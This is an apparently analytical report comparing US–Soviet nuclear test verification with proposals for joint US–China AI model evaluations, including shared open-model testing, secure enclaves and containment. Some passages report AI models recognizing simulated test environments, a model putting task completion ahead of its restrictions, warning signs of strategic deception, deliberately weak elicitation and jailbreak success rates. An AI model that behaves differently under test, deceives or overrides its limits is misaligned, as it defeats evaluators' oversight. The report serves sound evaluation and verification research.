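Missile inspections began with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of land-based missiles and allowed each to inspect the other. Both had to create new government agencies to do the work, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. The American one was the On-Site Inspection Agency. In July 1990, President Bush also put it in charge of monitoring under the test treaty.

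By mid-1992 the American and Soviet agencies had carried out more than 850 INF inspections. The American agency had grown from about 250 people to 604 in one year. Its staff included linguists, escorts and logistics specialists, whose jobs did not depend on personal ties to physicists in Sarov. In May 1992 the heads of the two agencies jointly briefed Middle Eastern governments on how inspections worked.

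The practice also spread to more important weapons. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, signed in July 1991, covered long-range missiles, bombers and submarines. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, Soviet inspectors came to an air base in Texas that September to record the features of American bombers. Inspections continued unchanged when the Soviet Union dissolved.

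The last treaty in this series, New START, came into force in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector could choose a missile and count the covered warheads on it, but did not measure them or see how they were made.

These inspections continued after February 2014. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile and bomber bases for another six years, even as the two governments kept their weapon scientists apart and Russia ended the security program. The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. The State Department told Congress in January 2023 that this violated the treaty, and the next month President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia said it would still respect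 the treaty's limits, but American inspectors could no longer confirm that.

New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Its legal requirement to allow inspections had kept inspectors traveling during one serious quarrel between the two countries, but was not enough to restart the visits after a two-year gap. A government probably finds it easier to let a scheduled inspection go ahead than to order a new one during a war.

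### China and the accusation of 2026

Neither the laboratory exchange with China in the 1990s nor the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security (COE) in Beijing led to a joint verification practice.

One small exception took place in a third country. In September 2007, when North Korea was disabling its nuclear complex at Yongbyon, a team of American, Russian and Chinese specialists entered some of the buildings for a verification exercise, according to Hecker. The United States and Russia also cooperated closely on the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear program, although in 2014 they had stopped their own scientists from meeting. Rivals evidently find it easier to check another country together than to open their own sites to each other.

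On February 6, 2026, the day after New START expired, State Department official Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted very small nuclear tests. The United States interprets the 1996 test ban treaty, which China has signed but not ratified, as prohibiting nuclear explosions of any size. China denies the charge. It has also rejected calls to join arms talks with the United States and Russia, saying that "one should not ask the restrained to do more." China has an estimated 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000.

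The two governments have no agreed way to settle the matter. The 1990 protocol binds only Washington and Moscow, and it does not cover tests this small. The 1996 treaty does not allow inspections until it comes into force. From a distance, a very small explosion may also be hard to tell from an ordinary mine blast, and Chinese institutes had declined the joint study of mine blasts that might have helped.

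Even a good measurement might not settle whether a country has conducted a nuclear test. Hecker recommends that the countries try to agree on a definition of zero yield, which suggests they may define it differently. Weapon designers can do experiments on plutonium that release no nuclear energy, or almost none, and a government with a looser definition could permit an experiment that another would call a test. All three countries still do weapons research at their old test sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role*, so activity there is weak evidence of a test. In October 2023 a Russian deputy foreign minister suggested that the United States might be preparing for a test in Nevada.

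The dispute resembles the one over Soviet tests in the 1980s, but Washington and Moscow had both accepted a numerical limit in a treaty, and each eventually let the other measure an explosion. Without a shared limit or such measurements, an accusation against China can go unresolved indefinitely, whether or not it is true.

An accusation that nobody can check could do more than damage relations. Hecker expects tiny tests to help China keep its warheads safe and reliable, but not to produce much more advanced ones. Large tests would matter far more. China has conducted about 45 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, so China has more to learn from new ones. If such an accusation became a reason for the United States to resume testing, China would have an excuse to collect the data it lacks.

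### What the expert dialogues could do

For most of this period, American and Chinese weapons specialists had contact mainly through unofficial meetings. In 2020, Brad Roberts assessed Track 1.5 dialogues, in which officials take part alongside outside experts without formally representing their governments. According to Hecker, Roberts found that the dialogues had brought no lasting change in policy and had done little to reduce mistrust.

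Hecker's workshops support that judgment, although he values them highly. Between 2004 and 2010 he visited North Korea seven times and talked with Chinese weapon scientists in Beijing after each trip. The Chinese compared what he had seen with the early years of their own program, and both sides reported to their governments. He also briefed every American administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's on North Korea, but concedes that his assessments had little effect on policy. Both sides learned more about North Korea, but neither gained the right to see inside the other's laboratories.

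The meetings were also vulnerable to politics. After 2013, China severely restricted foreign travel for its participants, so most of the workshops had to take place in Beijing.

### The four checks applied

The missile inspections were not among the four programs, but they provide a useful comparison.

| Practice | Used again? | Survived a political break? | Reached more sensitive objects? | Could a side act on a finding? |
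|---|---|---|---|---|
| JVE and the 1990 protocol | Once for certain, probably twice, only in Nevada | Yes, through the Soviet collapse, but testing soon stopped | No, the cables moved farther from the device | Yes, under a treaty in force |
| US–Russian laboratory programs | Security work for about 20 years; warhead measurement only in demonstrations | No, most of it ended in 2014 | Partly, from physics to stored plutonium and some warhead sites | Only by withholding money or help |
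| US–Russian missile inspections | Yes, for about 30 years with one gap | Yes in 1991 and 2014, no after 2022 | Yes, from medium-range to long-range weapons | Yes, with a formal charge of violation |
| US–China laboratory exchange | No | No, it ended in 1999 | No | No |
| Center of Excellence (COE) | Courses continue, but they verify nothing | Official American work had largely ended by 2026 | No | No |

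### Alignment, law or trust?

The history of China's weapons laboratories fits well with the idea that political alignment decides whether cooperation lasts. Their exchange with the Americans lasted about five years, while their ties with Russian laboratories have lasted for decades.

Russia's contacts with China's nuclear weapons scientists began in 1992, the year the directors of the American and Russian laboratories first visited each other. In May 1993 a team from Snezhinsk traveled to Mianyang to do experiments on calibrating pressure sensors, which are useful in developing nuclear weapons. That July, Viktor Mikhailov, by then Russia's atomic energy minister, received the president of the China Academy of Engineering Physics. Hecker and his colleagues found from Russian publications that these contacts dealt mainly with weapons science and much less with security or safeguards.

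In June 2020 the academy's president sent pandemic medical supplies to Sarov and Snezhinsk, with a letter about the laboratories' long and continuing cooperation. Hecker concludes that the cooperation continues to this day. There is little public evidence, and the letter does not show how much work the laboratories were doing together, but nothing suggests a break like the one in 1999.

None of the known Chinese–Russian work was verification, however. No treaty required the two countries to count each other's warheads, and their scientists met to do physics. Political alignment may keep laboratories in touch for decades without giving them a reason to check each other. It also does not explain why American and Russian inspectors kept visiting each other's bases after 2014, when their governments were imposing sanctions on each other.

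Legal obligation explains those visits better. In 2014, during the same dispute, the two governments ended their optional work but kept the inspections that a treaty required. The nuclear research agreement they signed in September 2013 also supports this explanation, since it allowed joint projects but required none, and it went unused.

Law was not the only difference between New START and the security programs. Under New START, each country inspected the other and got information it wanted about its rival's missiles. In the security programs, only Russia opened its buildings, mostly to satisfy an American worry. Russia might have continued the New START inspections after 2014 even without a legal duty, because it wanted its own inspectors at American bases. The effects of law and mutual benefit are hard to separate, partly because governments rarely bind themselves to inspections that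 don't benefit them.

A legal duty to verify can also fall out of practice when the activity it regulates stops. The test treaty remains in force, but the skills its protocol called for went out of use when there were no large explosions to measure. New START's verification duty ended when the treaty expired.

The participants emphasize personal trust, which explains a lot about how the laboratory work began. Sarov and Los Alamos went on doing magnetic-field experiments together for 15 years after 1993, PONARS Eurasia reports. But Kassianova, who is sympathetic to this view, also found that the scientists always obeyed their governments' security rules. Several from both countries told her, "We always knew where the boundary was." That discipline made the cooperation safe enough for the governments to allow, but it also meant the scientists stopped when told to.

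Trust between scientists can outlast their joint work without reviving it. In 2018, Snezhinsk scientists sent congratulations to their American colleagues on the 30th anniversary of the JVE, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Hecker and Hu Side were still on good terms in 2004 and wanted their laboratories to work together again, but they could not overcome the dispute over General Qian's letter. They could hold workshops, which needed only a university and a foundation grant, but a measurement inside a weapons laboratory needed the agreement of both governments.

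## Which of the nuclear protections would work for AI models?

The protections that limit what can leave a test would carry over best to AI. Agreed equipment, questions fixed in advance and a barrier that releases only a result have at least partial counterparts. Seals would help less because a thief can copy a model without removing it, and duplicate equipment would help less because a tester cannot hand over secret questions for inspection. Rivals could avoid many of these problems by starting with a model that is already public.

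### How a model test differs from a weapon test

The American team near Semipalatinsk could not have carried off the Soviet device, which the explosion destroyed anyway, but a visitor to an AI developer might copy the model's weights. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container, and an inventory shows that plutonium is missing, but neither would reveal a copy. The owner therefore has to stop the data from leaving. The 1990 protocol did this with data on the weapon's electromagnetic pulse by putting a switch in the inspectors' cables.

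In 1988 each government could promise access because it owned the device and the site. American frontier models belong to private companies, which can turn down even a friendly government. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the American company Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before.

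Test-ban inspectors could give the host a duplicate set of cables and recorders to take apart, because knowing how the equipment works doesn't change the explosion's yield. Evaluators can hand over a copy of their software, but not of their secret questions, because a developer could train its model on them and a weapon builder could learn from them. For less dangerous subjects, evaluators could adapt the protocol's random draw. They would write 400 questions, and the host would pick 200 at random to inspect, leaving the other 200 for the test. The host could check that the questions were fair without seeing the ones used in the test.

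A surveying error could make a nuclear test's yield look too large or too small, but poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. A developer testing its own model could get a low score by deliberately putting little effort into elicitation, and the result would look honest.

The two governments also lack a limit like 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the same in Nevada and Kazakhstan, but a score of 60% means little without knowing how hard the test was. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a joint exercise by several governments' AI institutes, found that the choice of benchmark, a standard set of tasks, affected success rates more than any other variable studied. Two governments would have to agree on a test and a level before an information barrier could give a yes-or-no result.

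Model tests do have one large advantage over nuclear tests because evaluators can run the same task many times. Nobody could repeat either of the two explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment (JVE). If the model is public, both countries can also test identical copies.

### Five ways to test together

The arrangements below run from the least exposure to the most.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | What could leak | Nuclear counterpart | Has anyone tried it? |
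|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods | Guidance, software and harmless sample tasks | Shared ways to design and report tests | Elicitation skill | Courses at the Beijing center | Yes, in a network without China |
| Both sides testing one open-weight model | A public model and agreed tasks | Two sets of scores to compare | Elicitation skill and any unpublished tasks | Both teams measuring one explosion | Yes, in the same network |
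| Each side testing its own models and exchanging results | Scores and descriptions of the tests | Claims about each side's models | How capable each side's models are | Exchange of past yields in 1988 | Not formally between Washington and Beijing |
| One side's tests on the other's model in a secure enclave | Encrypted weights and questions | Only what both sides agreed to release | Weights or questions, if the hardware or code fails | Information barrier | Yes, between partners |
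| Visiting evaluators at a developer | Specialists and their questions | The fullest findings | Weights, questions, methods and knowledge of staff | Teams at the test sites in 1988 | Yes, with American and British evaluators |

### Exchanging methods

Evaluators can compare how they design tests without showing each other a model. UK AISI and its counterparts do this in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union but not China. In 2026 the network finished its first guide to best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers how to choose benchmarks, make scores comparable, improve elicitation and keep records of each run.

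Canada's institute has argued for being open about the purpose and method of an evaluation while withholding test sets on weapons and hacking and any methods for getting past safeguards. The instructors in Beijing could follow a similar rule by teaching with invented numbers, and an AI evaluator could use a harmless organism to teach how to design a biology test.

Advice on elicitation is the part most likely to help a rival improve its own models. Bucknall and colleagues see little risk in writing down what all parties already know. They worry more about verification tools that rivals build together, because one side could hide a way to fake compliance in them. They propose developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Some evaluation software is already public. UK AISI announced in June 2026 that it was releasing parts of the software behind its own evaluations.

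### Both sides testing the same open model

The network's joint exercises show what a shared test looks like. An early one compared how well models followed safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, which the network published in July 2025 and Seah and colleagues describe in detail, tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps.

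In the cybersecurity part, testers from UK AISI, the European Union's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F. The models attempted hacking exercises from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). The American testing office had written the version of Cybench the testers used. Each model tried each task ten times under the same starting conditions. The teams then changed one condition at a time to see what affected the score.

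Most changes made little difference. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the tools had a significant effect. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on a task, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened the performance of one of the two models. Seah and colleagues call that model Model E in their statistical analysis but Model F in their closing recommendations, so even the agreed record of a joint test needs to be checked by someone else.

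Faults in the test environment were a bigger problem. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed it every time. Seah and colleagues think more capable models would probably have worked around many of these faults. Even so, the scores may have understated what the two models could do.

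In the latest joint exercise, which was smaller, South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak sensitive data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. The earlier exercise had shown that agents can struggle to handle sensitive data properly even when nobody is attacking them (Singapore AISI, 2026). What counts as a leak often depends on context, such as who will read a message, so human and automated graders may disagree.

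An American and a Chinese team could test the same open-weight model on public tasks with little risk, since the weights are already public. Comparing their results could show how their methods differ, just as one explosion near Semipalatinsk helped seismologists correct their estimates. The tests would reveal much less about the closed models that worry officials most.

### When two teams get different scores

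Suppose an American and a Chinese team test the same open model on 200 tasks each, with one attempt per task. The American team reports that the model succeeded on 120 tasks (60%), and the Chinese team reports 104 (52%). The gap might mean that one team is better at eliciting the model's capabilities, or it might be luck.

The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary by chance. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the gap is:

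√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.049

The gap of 0.08 is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. Two teams with identical methods would get a gap at least this large about once in nine comparisons, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. With about 300 tasks per team, the same gap would have reached the usual standard of about two standard errors.

The calculation changes if both teams use the same 200 tasks, because the hard tasks are then hard for both. Only the tasks on which one team succeeded and the other failed matter for the comparison. The standard error of the difference in successes is roughly the square root of the number of these tasks. If the teams' results differ on 100 tasks, the difference of 16 successes is still 1.6 standard errors. If they differ on only 40, it is about 2.5, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The teams can't work out this number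 from their overall percentages, so they need to exchange results task by task.

Repeated attempts would also help, because a single attempt at each task gives little evidence of how reliably a model can do it. In the network's exercise, Model E had mixed results on 49% of the Intercode tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and Model F had mixed results on 57%. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off.

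If the gap remains after five attempts per task, the teams should swap set-ups. If the Chinese team runs the American software and instructions unchanged on its own machines and scores about 60%, the set-up explains the gap. If it still scores 52%, the cause is probably the machines, the copy of the model or the grading. The teams can then change one setting at a time and read each other's logs for faults like the misnamed file.

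In 1988 the governments agreed that the cable in the same hole as the device would provide the true measurement. AI evaluators have no such instrument. But since poor elicitation lowers scores, they could agree to accept the higher score unless the other team shows that some of the successes it counts were false, for example because the model had seen the answers in training.

### Exchanging results on each side's own models

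In June 1988, Washington and Moscow each gave the other the yields of five of its past nuclear tests. In an AI version, each country would test its own models at home and send the other the scores, with a description of the method. Neither would share its model weights or test questions.

The test scores themselves would be sensitive, because a model's hacking score could show a rival government whether the other side has a useful weapon or is behind. Once the two sides agreed on a threshold, they could reveal less by reporting only whether a model is above it.

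The receiving government would also find these claims harder to check than the yield of a nuclear test. Seismologists could estimate a Soviet yield from another continent. An American evaluator could test the public version of a Chinese model, but its safeguards might hide the relevant abilities, and the evaluator could not test an unreleased model. Practice on a shared open model would show whether the Chinese team's methods were sound, but not whether it had reported honestly.

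A correction learned on one model might not apply to another. Temperature affected Models E and F differently, just as rock in Nevada and Kazakhstan affected P waves differently. If the Chinese team scored eight points lower on an open model, adding eight points to all its later scores would be a mistake.

Grading adds another difficulty. In the part of the exercise on fraud and data leaks, the institutes had two other models judge whether agents had behaved safely. These models disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the model. They were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin. Teams that each used automated graders in their own language might therefore get errors in opposite directions. An exchange of results would need to include a sample graded by people from both countries, the number of tasks and the margin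 of error. Seah and colleagues recommend that evaluators always report the last two.

### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs agreed code on data its operator should be unable to read. It is the closest AI counterpart to an information barrier, because each side can put in secret data and take out only the agreed result.

In the factory, the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in working memory, so the company that runs the data center cannot read it. The chip also signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, and any change to the software changes the measurement. Each side can therefore compare the measurement with the value it expects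 before sending anything secret.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how to build a test on this hardware:

1. One side rents the machine, and both sides check its signed measurement.
2. Each side can upload a fake model or fake questions, so that the other can write code that will work with the real ones.
3. Both sides upload their real secrets and the code to use them. Each may black out the parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
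4. A program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network.
5. Once both sides approve the code, the machine runs the test, releases the result to whichever side they chose and shuts down.

Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops the software, tried an early version in 2024, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology data set as stand-ins for the real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on one call. The machine needed only 71 seconds to receive the data, process it and return the result. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test.

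On August 27, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by Google DeepMind and several partners, with real secrets on both sides. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

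This was progress for evaluators, because earlier ways of testing private models had protected evaluators' secrets especially poorly, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). But Trask and colleagues report no scores for Gemini, so their paper is evidence that the procedure works, not that it gives the same results as an ordinary test.

The pilot also fell short of its own design. Gemini's code relied on private Google functions, which AVERI knew the evaluators could not fully inspect or check against an approved list, and it accepted this. Outsiders could not exactly rebuild the operating system from its published source, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on the machine's software. Google also owned the model and ran the data center. AVERI therefore had to trust Google at several points where the design was meant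 to reduce the need for trust. That was reasonable between partners who mainly wanted to keep test questions out of future training data. A Chinese institute would be unlikely to trust Google in this way, and an American agency would be just as unlikely to trust a Chinese cloud company.

Another limit is size, because the pilot's model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip and the largest models need many linked machines. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could reveal information about a model. Trask and colleagues plan to try bigger clusters next. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the secrets of both developers and data owners.

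### Who would trust the enclave?

In a nuclear inspection, only the host needed certification, the assurance that the equipment leaks no secrets. In an enclave test, both sides need certification because both put a secret into the machine. The tester also needs authentication, the assurance that the result is genuine. The developer needs it too if someone is going to publish the result.

Published software makes certification easier than it was for the nuclear engineers. If the software is reproducible, anyone can rebuild it from the source and see whether the measurement matches. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who gets a different value can expose a substitution. This is a stronger check than taking apart a duplicate recorder, because a software measurement changes if even one character does.

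Authentication is harder, because the measurement identifies the software but does not prove that the weights belong to the model the company sells. A developer could load a weaker model, much as a host could submit spare plutonium and keep the warhead. The evaluator could ask the model in the enclave and the public version the same harmless questions and compare the answers, but this would not work for an unreleased model, which has no public version.

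A model may also behave differently during a test. In AVNG, the American-Russian system for checking plutonium, engineers could hide the secure mode from the detectors, but evaluators cannot be as sure that a model won't recognize a test. In the English part of the network's exercise, the testers noticed at least seven cases in which an agent seemed aware that its environment was simulated.

Both assurances ultimately depend on who makes the chips. The 2026 pilot used Intel and Nvidia chips, and the 2024 pilot used AMD and Nvidia chips. All three companies are American. The lowest layer of software on an Intel or AMD processor is secret, so no outsider can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues answer that this layer is identical for every customer, which makes it hard to use against any one customer. The nuclear engineers preferred old chips for a similar reason.

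Trask and colleagues argue that cheating would require the data center company and the chip maker to work together. A business customer can reasonably consider this unlikely, but a Chinese security officer would not if both companies were American and answered to the same government. An American officer would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Researchers have also published attacks that weakened the protection such hardware provides.

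The two sides could run the same test on two machines, one with American chips and one with Chinese chips. This would help authentication, because a rigged machine would probably produce a different score from the other machine. It would make certification harder, because a flaw in either machine could reveal the secrets. American export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips, so the American machine might have to stay outside China.

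These problems matter less when the secrets are less valuable. An enclave might be good enough for testing an older private model with moderately sensitive questions, even if neither government would trust one with its best model or its list of hard steps in making a weapon.

### Evaluators inside a developer

Evaluators learn most when they work directly with a developer's staff and systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's frequent technical discussions with American and British government evaluators, and daily contact during critical phases. Evaluators with this kind of access can ask why a model failed, request a version with weaker safeguards and try again the next day. Some tests, such as those that examine the model's internal activity, also require direct access to the weights.

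Several rules from the 1990 protocol would also work in an AI company's offices. The two sides could limit the number of visitors, agree on routes and let only the host take photographs. These rules protect objects and rooms, but they would do less to limit what visitors learn in conversation. A few months of meetings could teach a visitor how an AI company organizes its research, which is the kind of knowledge Hecker thought China had gained from American laboratories.

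The visitors would also be at risk, because anything they typed into the developer's machines might stay there. Trask and colleagues note that developers already promise not to keep test questions, in contracts and through systems designed not to record them, but testers have to trust those promises. An American agency could take an American company to court for breaking such a contract, but a Chinese agency would have much less confidence in that remedy.

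No American or Chinese evaluators are known to have worked inside the other country's leading developers in this way. The rules for such access are still developing even among friendlier organizations. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is based on three workshops on the subject that the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research center, held in late 2025.

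### Keeping the test contained

In 2026, AI models under test reached the computer systems of real organizations. A joint test of hacking ability could therefore harm people outside the test, so the two governments would have to agree beforehand on how to contain the model and who would be liable.

Responsibility was simpler in the 1988 nuclear tests, because each country exploded its own device on its own territory. In a joint AI test, an American model running on a computer in a third country might attack a hospital's network while working on a Chinese task. The American developer could blame the task, the Chinese evaluators could blame the model, and both could blame the company that ran the computer. An agreement would need to settle who monitors the test, who informs a victim and who pays for the damage.

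Cutting the test machine off from the internet is the most obvious protection, but it makes some tests less useful. In the network's exercise on fraud and data leaks, the testers wrote tools that only simulated sending an email or transferring money. Seah and colleagues explain that this avoided unexpected effects in the real world but made the test less realistic. To test hacking ability offline, evaluators would need a practice network that already contains everything the tasks require.

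An enclave would make containment harder to supervise, because it hides what the model is doing from everyone outside. Trask and colleagues speculate that the hardware could help by stopping the machine if a model tried to change its own weights or the software around it, since the measurement would no longer match. But the measurements they describe happen when the software loads, so it is unclear whether they would catch a model that exploited a flaw in a program already running.

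In this design, only the side that starts the enclave can turn it off. Rivals should both be able to. One side might turn it off to stop a test that was going badly, but the other would notice.

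## Should American and Chinese evaluators test AI models together now?

American and Chinese evaluators could reasonably start with a model that is already public and tasks that aren't secret. That would expose little and would show whether they get the same results from the same model. Nuclear history gives much less support for letting either side test the other's unreleased models. In early December 2026, the two governments were planning to exchange testing methods, but there was no public sign that either had proposed a joint test.

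### What the two governments have agreed

The official talks grew out of trade negotiations. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and discussed AI alongside tariffs and investment. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent wanted a common approach to the main risks, such as runaway AI agents and non-state hackers.

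Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their passages on AI, which appear side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, and neither mentions testing. The American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

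On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

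After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the governments left this out of their written statements, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor it. The United States and the Soviet Union also spent years promising to respect the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) without an agreed way to check it, but that limit was numerical and in writing.

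The next round of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. It is unclear whether the round took place. On November 24, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Evaluators would have more to contribute to that discussion than to an incident channel, which is used only after something has gone wrong.

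Including AI in the trade talks gives the issue regular meetings and powerful sponsors, but also ties AI safety to the dispute over computer chips. On November 16, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

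Knight and Singer's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) instead recommends narrow talks kept separate from the rest of the relationship. Knight and Singer think the two governments' official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 failed because Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. A dialogue led by a treasury secretary and a vice-premier could fail in the same way unless specialists do the detailed work. In 1987, Washington and Moscow added specialists from their weapons laboratories when their diplomats could not agree on how to verify the test treaty.

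### Who the Chinese evaluators would be

Lee and Hedlin explain in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that several Chinese bodies share oversight of AI, including the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the main economic planning agency. A Slovene version of their article, Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, adds that many of the most skilled specialists work in research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models. So neither a Chinese institute nor CAISI, the American testing office, could offer an unreleased model for a joint test.

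The most likely partner is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions formed in 2025. Knight and Singer favor it because its researchers understand the technology and are close to the government. One member, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, evaluated 18 language models in seven risk areas in July 2025. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and warning signs that several would deceive people strategically.

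Another candidate is Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company that recently assessed version 4.1 of DeepSeek's model. It found large safety improvements over earlier DeepSeek models, but also cases in which the model put finishing a task ahead of its own restrictions (Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*). Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the state newspaper that this did not mean his company had found problems specific to DeepSeek. A Chinese company has reason to be tactful about a national champion like DeepSeek, so a joint project would need to publish results for each task as well as a summary.

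Chinese authorities have also started building their own safety benchmark. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), it addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. American government testers concentrate on hacking and weapons, so the two countries might agree that testing is needed but want to test different things.

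The American side also has weaknesses. Lee and Hedlin write that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities to the government, so Washington might have little information to send through the new channel. They put CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, more than the $10 million the Associated Press reported but still about a sixth of the British institute's.

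### What supporters recommend

Bucknall and colleagues listed four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety. The work could speed up dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They judged four areas of research against these dangers and preferred verification methods and shared protocols. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so the areas they found less dangerous may not be the most useful.

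They also found that scientists in the two countries already know each other. Since 2017, American researchers have written more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country. American and Soviet weapon designers had far less contact before 1988. The university co-authors could introduce American and Chinese government testers to each other, as the physicist Yang Fujia did for the two countries' weapons laboratories.

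Knight and Singer propose that the two countries share their methods for finding risks but not their findings. The countries could discuss how to organize a red team, a group that tries to break a model's safeguards, without revealing which tricks work. They could also compare how to run laboratory studies in which volunteers with different levels of training attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure, some with help from an AI model and some with only published papers. Experts would discuss the laboratory's safety rules and the choice of stand-in, but not how they get the most help out of the model. The countries could also discuss filters that sit outside a model, but not safeguards that require access to its inner workings.

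They argue that the United States would benefit because Chinese models are widely available and easy to misuse. They cite American government research in which R1-0528, a DeepSeek model, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard methods of bypassing safeguards drew harmful answers from it 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American systems. Criminals anywhere can download Chinese models, so better Chinese safeguards would protect Americans too. The United States had the same reason to explain Permissive Action Links to the Soviet Union.

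Their other historical example is weaker. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. After an international outcry, China tightened its rules until they resembled Western ones, at least on paper. This shows that China will adopt foreign safety standards under pressure from a scandal, but it wrote the new rules itself, and the case involved no joint testing.

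Scott Singer is also an author of the Bucknall study, so the two works do not independently support each other. Neither proposes that evaluators from both countries test the same powerful model together. Although both cite Cold War history, their recommendations are closer to the Beijing training center than to the Joint Verification Experiment (JVE).

At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, several Chinese specialists also favored working with the United States on safety risks, though they rejected recent calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development (DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*). Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. Knight and Singer also use aviation as a model, pointing out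 that Boeing and Airbus compete under shared safety rules.

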